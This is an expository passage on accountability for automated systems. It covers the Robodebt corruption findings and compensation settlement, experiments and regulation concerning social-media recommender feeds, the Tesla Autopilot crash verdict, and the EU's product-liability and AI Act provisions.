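The report traced how the warning about the law disappeared between the February briefing and the March cabinet proposal. It found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the warning was gone, even though he knew the plan still involved averaging. Holmes also said that Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services from 2016, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to distract from complaints about the scheme.

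A further chapter referred individuals to other bodies for possible action. Holmes asked the government to keep it sealed to avoid prejudicing future trials, and the names in it stayed secret for more than two years. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek promised to release the chapter once the investigations were complete. The Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the chapter is now public and that it recommended investigations by the federal police, the anti-corruption commission, a legal body and several public-service authorities.

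### Compensation for what officials may have known

Many of the documents the Royal Commission published had not been available to the recipients' lawyers in 2021. In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used these documents to seek a late appeal against the settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that an official acted unlawfully and either knew it or was recklessly indifferent to it. It also requires proof that the official meant to cause harm, knew that harm was likely or recklessly ignored the risk.

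In September 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced that the government had agreed to settle for A$475 million in compensation, the largest class-action settlement in Australian history (Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). The compensation was on top of the refunds and the earlier A$112 million. The government would also pay up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

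Justice Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. He thought it would have been hard for the recipients to prove what individual officials were thinking, but that if they succeeded, it would have been "smooth sailing" to make the government liable for those officials. He considered the case stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were widely known. These were only estimates of the claim's chances, because no court tried it. The government, not the officials, pays the settlement.

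People who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, as can relatives and partners who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a Robodebt contributed to. People whose debts were based on payslips they supplied in reply to a Robodebt letter receive nothing, because the government never used averaging to calculate what they owed.

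The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered and that the scheme's total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026). Individual payments should start in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

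### Two corruption findings and four people cleared

The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigates serious corruption in the federal government. It first decided not to investigate the six people the Royal Commission referred to it, because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*). After complaints, the official who oversees the commission found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge reconsidered the matter, and an investigation began in April 2025.

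The commission published its findings on 11 March 2026. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services during work on the 2015 cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared Morrison of corruption, along with three other officials, including Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services.

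Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution based on this report. The commission decides on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some of the most important admissions came from the commission's own hearings, and prosecutors cannot use them in a criminal trial. An inquiry that obtains candid answers this way may therefore establish what happened without making punishment easier.

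Morrison maintains that his departments gave him wrong advice. AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair* quotes his statement that he "relied upon, and followed, that advice". He also told the Royal Commission that Human Services had described averaging as an established practice when recipients did not respond. Holmes rejected that evidence. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission, however, attributed his failure to notice that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

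The defence is reasonable up to a point, because a minister can't check every legal claim in a cabinet paper, and this paper stated that no new law was necessary. But Morrison had signed a briefing that stated the opposite only weeks earlier. Holmes thought the contradiction obliged him to ask about it, because a minister must make sure cabinet is properly informed. A minister can fail in that duty without being corrupt, so the two bodies' conclusions about him are compatible.

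### The formula and the files

The formula showed that the debts were unlawful, which was enough to make the government return the money. It also supported the charge of carelessness, since any competent official should have noticed that people's wages vary. But it could not show who had received the legal warning, who had removed it from the cabinet proposal, or who had kept it from the Ombudsman. The evidence for those facts came from emails, drafts, briefings and testimony, most of which falls under what the New Zealand taxonomy calls process transparency.

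Federal Court judges Murphy, in 2021, and Beach, in 2026, both understood exactly how averaging worked. But Murphy had little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and leaned towards seeing it as a blunder. Beach had the Royal Commission's findings, so he could take seriously a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. Politics may also have affected the size of the second settlement, because the government that paid it had opposed the scheme and condemned it publicly.

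Records did not settle every question about responsibility. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a written report on the scheme, although the department paid for it in full. The anti-corruption commission asked PwC for documents about this and received eight, none of which recorded such an instruction. It already had most of the other documents it collected, yet it cleared four people against whom Holmes had made serious findings. Investigators can agree on which email someone read and still disagree about whether that person meant to deceive.

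Most of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations concern how officials treat recipients, give advice and keep records. Two deal directly with automated decisions. One is for the government to explain in plain language how its systems work and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and the other is for a body to audit them. Several others would make it harder to lose a warning like the one from 2014 by requiring officials to attach legal advice to cabinet proposals and document important decisions, and by giving them a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

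The last item on the list would end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, and the government would need a specific public-interest reason to withhold one. Rowland and her colleagues state that the government has accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, but that total covers the numbered recommendations and leaves out this one.

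## Social-media feeds: published code and measured effects

A reader could work out from Robodebt's one-line rule what it would do to a person with irregular wages, but nobody can work out the effects of the software that picks posts for a social-media feed from its code alone, because they depend on how millions of people respond to it. Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X, has published much of its ranking code since 2023, but the best evidence about the feed's effects on people comes from experiments that did not use the code.

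### How a feed learns from its own choices

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a user sees, and in what order. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) explains that a typical system first narrows a vast number of posts to a shortlist, using a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Nearly all the cells are empty, and the system fills them with predictions based on users who have behaved similarly. In a well-known Netflix dataset, 480,000 users had given 100 million ratings to 17,770 films, which fills just over 1% of the table. A neural network then scores each item on the shortlist, mainly by how likely the user is to click on it, share it or comment on it, and the highest-scoring items go to the top of the feed.

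Developers train the network on records of how users responded to earlier posts, and retrain it regularly because tastes and posts change. Users mostly react to what an earlier version of the system showed them, so the system learns from behaviour it helped to produce.

A crude example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a feed offers a man 100 posts a day, half about cooking and half about politics. He clicks on 10% of the cooking posts and 12% of the political ones, and each night the system sets the next day's mix in proportion to his clicks. The first day brings 5 clicks on cooking and 6 on politics, so politics gets 6/11 of the next day's feed, or about 55%. From then on, the ratio of political posts to cooking posts grows by a fifth every day:

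ratio after *n* days = 1.2ⁿ

After 10 days politics fills 86% of the feed, and after 20 days about 97%, although he still likes it only slightly more than cooking. The same code would show a woman with the opposite preference almost nothing but recipes. Someone who read the rule could see that small differences would grow, but would need the click rates to tell which topic would take over. Real systems also show people some items outside their known interests, which weakens the loop. The companies keep secret how they do this.

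Leerssen (2020), in *The Soap Box as a Black Box*, adds that users supply the posts as well as the clicks, and that groups of creators can work together to draw an audience towards more extreme material. Leerssen therefore argues that research should cover a platform's users as well as its algorithm. Clicks are also a poor guide to how the feed affects people, because they do not record whether someone slept badly or changed their mind about an election.

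### A proposal to experiment inside the companies

The Global Partnership on AI, an international body that governments set up in 2020, took up the problem in a project led by Alistair Knott, who co-wrote the New Zealand taxonomy of 2019. Colin Gavaghan was also a member of the project. In 2021 Knott and colleagues asked for transparency relating to the effects of companies' algorithms "rather than to their internal design". The 2019 taxonomy had no branch for evidence about effects.

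The project aimed to find out whether recommender systems lead people towards terrorist and violent extremist material. One reason for concern was that users are slightly more inclined to share posts that are angry, false or hostile to political opponents, and a feedback loop could magnify this tendency. Studies by researchers outside the companies had produced conflicting results. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, reviewed the methods used in these studies and found a weakness in each.

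| Outside method | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing populations | Polarisation in the US grew most among people over 65, who used social media less than others | Other differences between age groups could explain this |
| Logging volunteers' browsing | Americans who got news through social media used more politically divided sources | Volunteers may be unlike other users |
| Using data that platforms release | YouTube's recommendations led away from extreme channels | The data covered an anonymous viewer with no history |
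| Running automated accounts | Robot viewers on YouTube could reach more extreme right-wing channels from milder ones | Robots are poor imitations of people |
| Instructing volunteers | New Twitter users in East Jerusalem gave the system more or less information about themselves | The sample was small, and people may not follow instructions |

Most of these methods can only find correlations. Finding out whether a feed causes a change in people requires a randomised experiment, which companies routinely run and call an A/B test. A company might randomly assign some users the current ranking and others a modified one, then compare their behaviour a month later. Because the assignment was random, any large difference must come from the ranking. Companies mostly use these tests to find the version that keeps people on the platform longest.

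Knott and colleagues proposed using the same tests to measure how users respond to extremist material or hate speech. Outside researchers and company staff would agree on the design and register it in advance, so that the company couldn't report only the flattering results. Some outside researchers would work inside the company to check that the staff followed the plan, and both sides would publish the findings together. The researchers would not need the ranking code, and averages over large groups would not reveal trade secrets or anyone's private data.

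The 2022 report states that the project "won't be suggesting that companies should have legal responsibility" for the content their systems spread, and refers to well-known difficulties with that idea. One is that a company liable for billions of posts would have good reason to delete anything doubtful, including many lawful posts. The project wanted to establish whether the feeds did harm before anyone decided what to do about it. Its position on liability for posts leaves open whether a company should be held responsible for the design of the feed itself.

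Twitter looked like an ideal partner because it had already published such an experiment. When it introduced a learned feed in 2016, it kept a control group on a reverse-chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues later compared more than 11 million people in that group with more than 46 million who had the learned feed. The learned feed amplified political content in every country they examined, often more than doubling the chance that a user would see it. In all but one of the countries, it amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones. The study did not measure whether the feed changed people's beliefs. Twitter's staff, who had all of the code, said they did not know why the feed amplified right-wing politicians more.

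Twitter informally offered to run the extremism study in the same way. In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced a joint initiative to develop software to let outsiders analyse company data without copying it. Musk took over Twitter the following month. According to the NZ Herald, the entire team the New Zealand government had planned to work with disappeared.

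The initiative went ahead at other companies. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* describes audits at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of the recommendations. OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software, calls the pilot a success. It succeeded as a test of access, but these results describe what the systems recommended and do not answer the original question of whether recommendations change people's attitudes to extremism.

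### What Twitter and X published

On 31 March 2023 Twitter released much of the code for its main feed, "For You". Its engineers explained that the system collected about 1,500 candidate posts for each user and ranked them with a neural network of about 48 million parameters. The network estimated the probability of each possible reaction to a post, and the system multiplied each estimate by a fixed weight and added up the results. Twitter disclosed the weights a few days later. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, while a report to the moderators counted −369.

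Researchers could see from these numbers that the company prioritised replies over likes. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.185, outranking a post with a 30% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, which would score 0.15. Since people often reply to argue, a critic could reasonably suspect that the formula favoured provocative posts.

The release left out the trained network's parameters, the training data, the advertising system and parts of the code that deal with abuse. In an essay that April, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found the published weights the most informative part and explained that most questions about the feed depend on the missing models and data. Readers noticed labels that marked whether an author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter deleted the labels and said its staff had used them only for statistics.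 Outsiders could not check that claim or confirm that the published code was the code in use.

In January 2026 X published the code of a replacement system, based on the type of network behind the chatbot Grok. Musk had promised to publish all the code that decides which posts and advertisements people see. According to the documentation, the developers had removed every hand-written feature and left the network to learn what is relevant from each user's past reactions. The system still adds up weighted predictions, but this time X withheld the weights. Researchers could therefore learn less about the company's priorities from the new code than from the old, and more of the feed's behaviour now depended on what the network had learned.

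Meanwhile, X was making it harder for outsiders to study the feed. In February 2023, weeks before the first code release, it ended free access to its data. Burnat and Davidson (2025) report in *The Accountability Paradox* that researchers then had to pay $5,000 a month for two million posts. They compared X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta up to the end of 2024 and found that none gave researchers measurements of how much its algorithms amplified particular content. Such measurements would have been more useful than the code for repeating Huszár's study.

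### Experiments on real feeds

Meta allowed one of the largest feed experiments around the time of the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and gave a random share of them a chronological feed for three months. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent less time on the platforms, saw more political and untrustworthy material, and showed no measurable change in political attitudes.

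Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had changed its ranking during the study as an emergency measure against election misinformation. The ordinary feed in the comparison was probably better than usual, so the study may have understated the harm that feed normally does. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, described the arrangement as "independence by permission" because Meta's staff controlled the data and knew which questions were worth asking. The Global Partnership's proposal has the same weakness, even with embedded researchers, because a company can end the cooperation at any time.

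In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the company's permission, using the choice of feeds available to every user. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Their article in *Nature*, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), reports that people who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was switched off.

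This may partly explain why Guess's team found so little. If a feed changes whom people follow, turning it off for three months comes too late to undo the change. But the study of X had to rely on volunteers to keep to their assigned setting, and X has since replaced the system the study tested.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered X feeds themselves. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic measures. The extension moved these posts up or down the feed for ten days. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder, according to the article in *Science* (2025). Ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts, and the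 extension did not work in the phone app, where many people read X.

The two studies of X weaken the Global Partnership's 2022 case against outside methods. Outsiders can now vary feeds at random, though only for thousands of volunteers and on platforms that allow it. Only a company can experiment on millions of people who have not volunteered, or test a ranking that users cannot choose.

### Europe's Digital Services Act

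The European Union has tried to require some of this access by law. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 applies to online services generally and sets the strictest rules for platforms with at least 45 million users a month in the EU. In *Regulating high-reach AI*, Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024) think the Act's most important innovations let regulators and researchers study a platform as a whole, because effects on society are not visible from any one person's feed. The Act's most important duties for recommender systems serve different aims.

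| Article | Duty or right | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and how users can change them | Inspection |
| 40 | The largest platforms must give data to regulators and approved researchers, and explain their algorithms to regulators on request | Inspection and evidence of effects |
| 34 | The largest platforms must assess the serious risks of their services every year, including risks to elections, children and mental health | Evidence of effects |
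| 41 | The largest platforms must appoint independent compliance officers | An answerable party |
| 13 | Companies with no office in the EU must appoint a representative, who can be liable for breaches | An answerable party |
| 54 | Users can seek compensation for losses that a breach has caused them | Liability |

A company can satisfy Article 27 with a short list of the signals it uses, from which a user would learn about as much as from being told that her benefit score came from a regression. Article 34 addresses a better question, what risks the platform poses, but the company answers it itself, subject to an outside audit. In their brief *How the DSA can enable a public science*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that companies have little incentive to test for harm or to publish what they find. They asked the European Commission to let approved researchers run A/B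 tests on the platforms, with the users' explicit consent and an ethical review like that for medical trials.

The Commission met part of this request. Its detailed rules on Article 40, adopted in July 2025, mention the results of companies' A/B tests among the data that researchers may apply for, but do not create a right to run new tests. A researcher can therefore apply for the results of a test Instagram has run, but cannot make Instagram test a question it would rather avoid. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers who had helped to prepare the rules, says that significant barriers remained in practice. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) argues for a broad reading of the researchers' rights.

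In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million. It found that the blue ticks X sold as a sign of verification were deceptive, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. X had by then been publishing ranking code for more than two years, but this did not satisfy the Act's separate duty to share data. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were making access to data too difficult for researchers.

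These cases concern openness, but in February 2026 the Commission turned to effects. It issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the harm its addictive design could do, especially to children. The finding named endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and the recommender system. A final decision would hold TikTok responsible for neglecting its duties under the Act, but a teenager who wanted compensation would still have to bring her own claim and prove that the breach had harmed her.

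### American trials over addictive design

American plaintiffs sued to hold social-media companies responsible, and obtained evidence about the platforms in the process. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law by misleading people about children's safety on its platforms, and set penalties of $375 million. A day later, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used their services since childhood.

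The Los Angeles judge told the jurors not to hold the companies liable for what other people had posted, because a federal law protects platforms from such claims. The plaintiff, known in court as Kaley, therefore based her case on features such as endless scrolling, automatic play and notifications. The jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger. It put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* gives the total award as $6 million. The judge let the verdict stand in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to AP (2026).

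Juries do not publish reasons, so we can only say what evidence they heard. The Los Angeles jury heard from Kaley, expert witnesses and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and saw internal company documents. One document described Project Myst, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, in which parental supervision had little connection with whether teenagers could control their use. In New Mexico, investigators had opened accounts in the names of invented children and recorded the sexual material and messages the accounts received. This was an outside audit, like ProPublica's study of court scores, but it relied on invented users instead of official records.

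The plaintiffs needed to show what the companies had built, what they knew about its dangers and what they told the public. Neither jury had to work out how a ranking network produces its scores. Court disclosure rules let the plaintiffs' lawyers obtain documents that no researcher could have obtained by asking.

The evidence that the platforms had caused Kaley's illness was weaker. Meta blamed her difficult home life and argued that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The law required only that the companies' negligence be a substantial factor. Studies of adolescents do not settle the question, because they generally find a correlation between social-media use and poor mental health, and their results are inconsistent. Even a perfect A/B test would measure an average effect over many users, which could support a claim like Kaley's but not prove it.

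Some critics of Meta also disliked the verdicts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns people to understand what they are cheering for. One difficulty is separating design from content. Endless scrolling wouldn't hook people without content that interests them, so a rule against addictive design may in practice make companies liable for what their users post.

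The largest case was settled before a verdict. In August 2026, a federal trial opened in Oakland, California, where lawyers for the states told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to children's mental health. Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. A week later, the company agreed to pay $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the deal came before Zuckerberg was due to testify. In October, Meta also settled with a teenager during another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

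Settlements bring money sooner than appeals do, but they end the questioning of witnesses and leave no finding about what the platforms did to anyone. The agreement with the states does require Meta to set daily time limits for children, stop notifications during school hours, check users' ages more reliably and restrict features that encourage social comparison, such as like counts. Meta has already tested hiding like counts. Knott and colleagues cite an Instagram A/B test, made public in 2021, in which this reduced users' scores for negative social comparison by 2%.

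## Liability for crashes and defective products: the Tesla Autopilot verdict and EU law

In August 2025, a jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash. The driver had been using Autopilot, software that steers the car and controls its speed using neural networks. The jurors could decide the case without learning how those networks worked, because most of the evidence was about what the car had recorded and what Tesla had told the public.

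A European Union law allows courts to presume that a product was defective if it is too complex for an injured person to prove what was wrong with it. The law covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes how George McGee crashed his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. He was driving along an unlit two-lane road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction, where the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

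McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later testified that watching for stop signs was his job, not the car's, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But he also testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. According to Fortune (2025), he settled with the victims separately, which left Tesla as the only defendant at the trial.

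### The data Tesla said it did not have

After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Engineers can use this file to make a video showing what the car detected and which commands it sent to the brakes and steering. The victims' lawyers began asking for the file in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers and that the car had never sent a complete snapshot.

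The police still had the car's computers. In August 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained them, and their experts recovered the whole file. The experts also found that the car had sent the file to Tesla after the crash, so the company had had it from the start. The lawyers accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven.

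Bloom refused both requests in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found that Tesla had searched negligently but had not wilfully withheld the data, and that the victims now had everything they needed for the trial. She ordered the company to pay the costs of recovering and analysing the file. In October 2025 a Florida state judge found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded orders to produce evidence, but Electrek reports that this was in a different case, involving a death and a car's suspension.

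The recovered data showed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car gave no audible warning and did not brake. It detected the stop sign from 61 metres away, which it covered in about 2.2 seconds. A warning then would have left McGee very little time to react, although automatic braking could have made the impact much less severe.

### What the jury needed to know

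Florida law has two tests for a defective design, and neither requires an account of how the product works inside. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the question is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

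The victims argued that the car lacked three features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists these features in order to dispute the victims' argument. The table lists each feature with the main evidence from the pre-trial order.

| Missing feature | Main evidence | Did the argument depend on the network's workings? |
|---|---|---|
| A block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads | The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it elsewhere | No |
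| A camera to check that the driver is watching the road | The car had locked McGee out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months | No |
| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | The car detected the Tahoe and did not brake | Partly |

The lockouts are probably the strongest evidence that the design failed to keep drivers attentive. After a driver ignored several warnings, the car disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive, but McGee had found that he could restore it by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again. On average he had Autopilot back within two and a half minutes, and he had already been locked out once on the day of the crash. Tesla has since introduced a one-week suspension. Bloom thought this undermined Tesla's argument that there was no evidence such a policy would change drivers' behaviour.

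The software's opacity affected only the argument about braking. Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems who testified for the victims, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed on their own. The victims' lawyers called the relationship between the systems "opaque" because complex algorithms controlled it. Tesla argued that Cummings therefore knew too little to testify on the point. Bloom held that explaining why the brakes had not worked was "unnecessary", because an expert could reliably say that the car had not performed as a reasonable consumer would expect.

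That ruling made Tesla's advertising important. A company commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In a 2017 talk, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. But such promises can affect what an ordinary consumer expects. When Tesla surveyed 675 drivers in Germany, 47 (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

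The victims also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. This claim went to trial partly because drivers might struggle to learn the risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025). The jury could judge how hard this was by looking at the manual.

The experts in this case needed to inspect the car's record of its own behaviour. The snapshot showed what went into the driving system and what came out. A full analysis of the network might have explained why the car ignored the Tahoe, but it would not have shown whether Tesla should have let McGee use Autopilot on that road.

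### One third of the blame, and $243 million

The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation for each victim, and dividing each share by 0.33 gives the full amount.

| | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | About $59 million | $70 million | About $129 million |
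| Tesla's 33% | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | | | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | | | $242.6 million |

Punitive damages punish a defendant and deter others, so they do not depend on what the victims lost. Here they make up more than four fifths of the total. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

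Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, so the limit here depends on whether the court counts the full compensation or only Tesla's share. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the jury's punitive award. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would cut the award by $72 million. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued for the second method and also argued that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case.

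### Tesla's defence and the appeal

Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding and not looking at the road, and his foot was on the accelerator. The victims' own experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have crashed at the same junction. Bloom answered that an injury can have more than one legal cause. The victims needed evidence that the design was probably a substantial factor, and she thought a jury could find that Autopilot had made McGee complacent.

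The Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups support Tesla's appeal. They argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane could stop for hazards that aren't there and be hit from behind. They also say that Tesla would have faced less risk of a lawsuit if it had offered no driver assistance, so the verdict amounts to an "innovation tax" on companies that add safety features.

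The point about phantom braking is serious, because a jury sees the crash that a feature might have prevented but not the crashes it might have caused. It does not apply to limiting the roads where Autopilot can be used. General Motors already limited its Super Cruise system to suitable highways, although Tesla objects that Super Cruise was a different kind of product because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. American accident investigators had also recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers after an earlier fatal crash. The innovation argument is weaker still if the jury punished Tesla for exaggerating what its feature could do, since a company can avoid such punishment by describing the feature accurately.

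The punitive damages may be harder to defend. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing a company when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. In another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025, reasoning that the features were state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal judges applying Florida law normally follow the state's appeals courts, so the outcome may depend on how similar the two cases are.

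Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer.

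Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's commentary *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested that when a company markets its technology as the start of an autonomous future, jurors might be more willing to blame the designers than the flawed people who use it. The jury found both Tesla and the driver at fault and assigned the driver the larger share.

### A presumption in place of an inspection

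The EU has had a shared law on defective products since 1985. Under the 1985 law, an injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage, but did not have to prove carelessness. With a learned system, proving the defect and causation could require an analysis that the claimant could not afford and the manufacturer did not want to help with.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) keeps this structure but changes how claimants can prove their case. It also states that software is a product, a point Gavaghan and colleagues found unsettled in 2019. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Products placed on the market before then stay under the old rules.

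Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so handing over millions of unlabelled numbers might not satisfy the order. American lawyers have long had broad powers to demand documents, but claimants in many European countries had much weaker ones.

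Article 10 says what a court must presume when evidence is missing or too hard to interpret.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
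| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last row matters most for AI. Suppose a heating controller uses a neural network to learn a family's habits, and one night it opens a valve fully and the boiler explodes. The family's expert can show from the controller's log that it sent the command, and can rule out a blocked pipe and a worn valve, but can't explain why the network sent it. Under the usual burden of proof, the family might lose because they can't identify the defect. Under Article 10, they can argue that the network's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and that a defect is nevertheless likely. If the court agrees, it presumes a defect, and the manufacturer loses unless it can rebut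 that presumption.

The burden of proof determines who loses when nobody can explain what happened. The manufacturer may understand its network no better than the family does, but it chose the design, and it can test the controller and improve its records. If it loses when the cause is unclear, it has a reason to build products it can explain later. The directive's introductory text also says that claimants don't have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make their case difficult, since that could require knowledge they lack.

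A court can use a presumption to decide who pays without identifying the fault, so the manufacturer might compensate the family and leave the same software in 10,000 other homes. The family also still needs some evidence, because under the last rule the court must find a defect or causal link likely before presuming it. An explosion and a log may be enough, but a person who merely suspects that an algorithm harmed them will have no comparable evidence.

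American courts use similar reasoning for ordinary machines. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over the explosion of a modified Mustang.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. The benefit applicant therefore could not use it to recover her rent money, no matter how opaque the software that scored her was.

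### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, imposes duties on the makers and users of AI before anyone is harmed. Three of its articles concern information about "high-risk" systems.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they run. Article 13 requires the maker to provide instructions to the organisation using the system, covering matters such as accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

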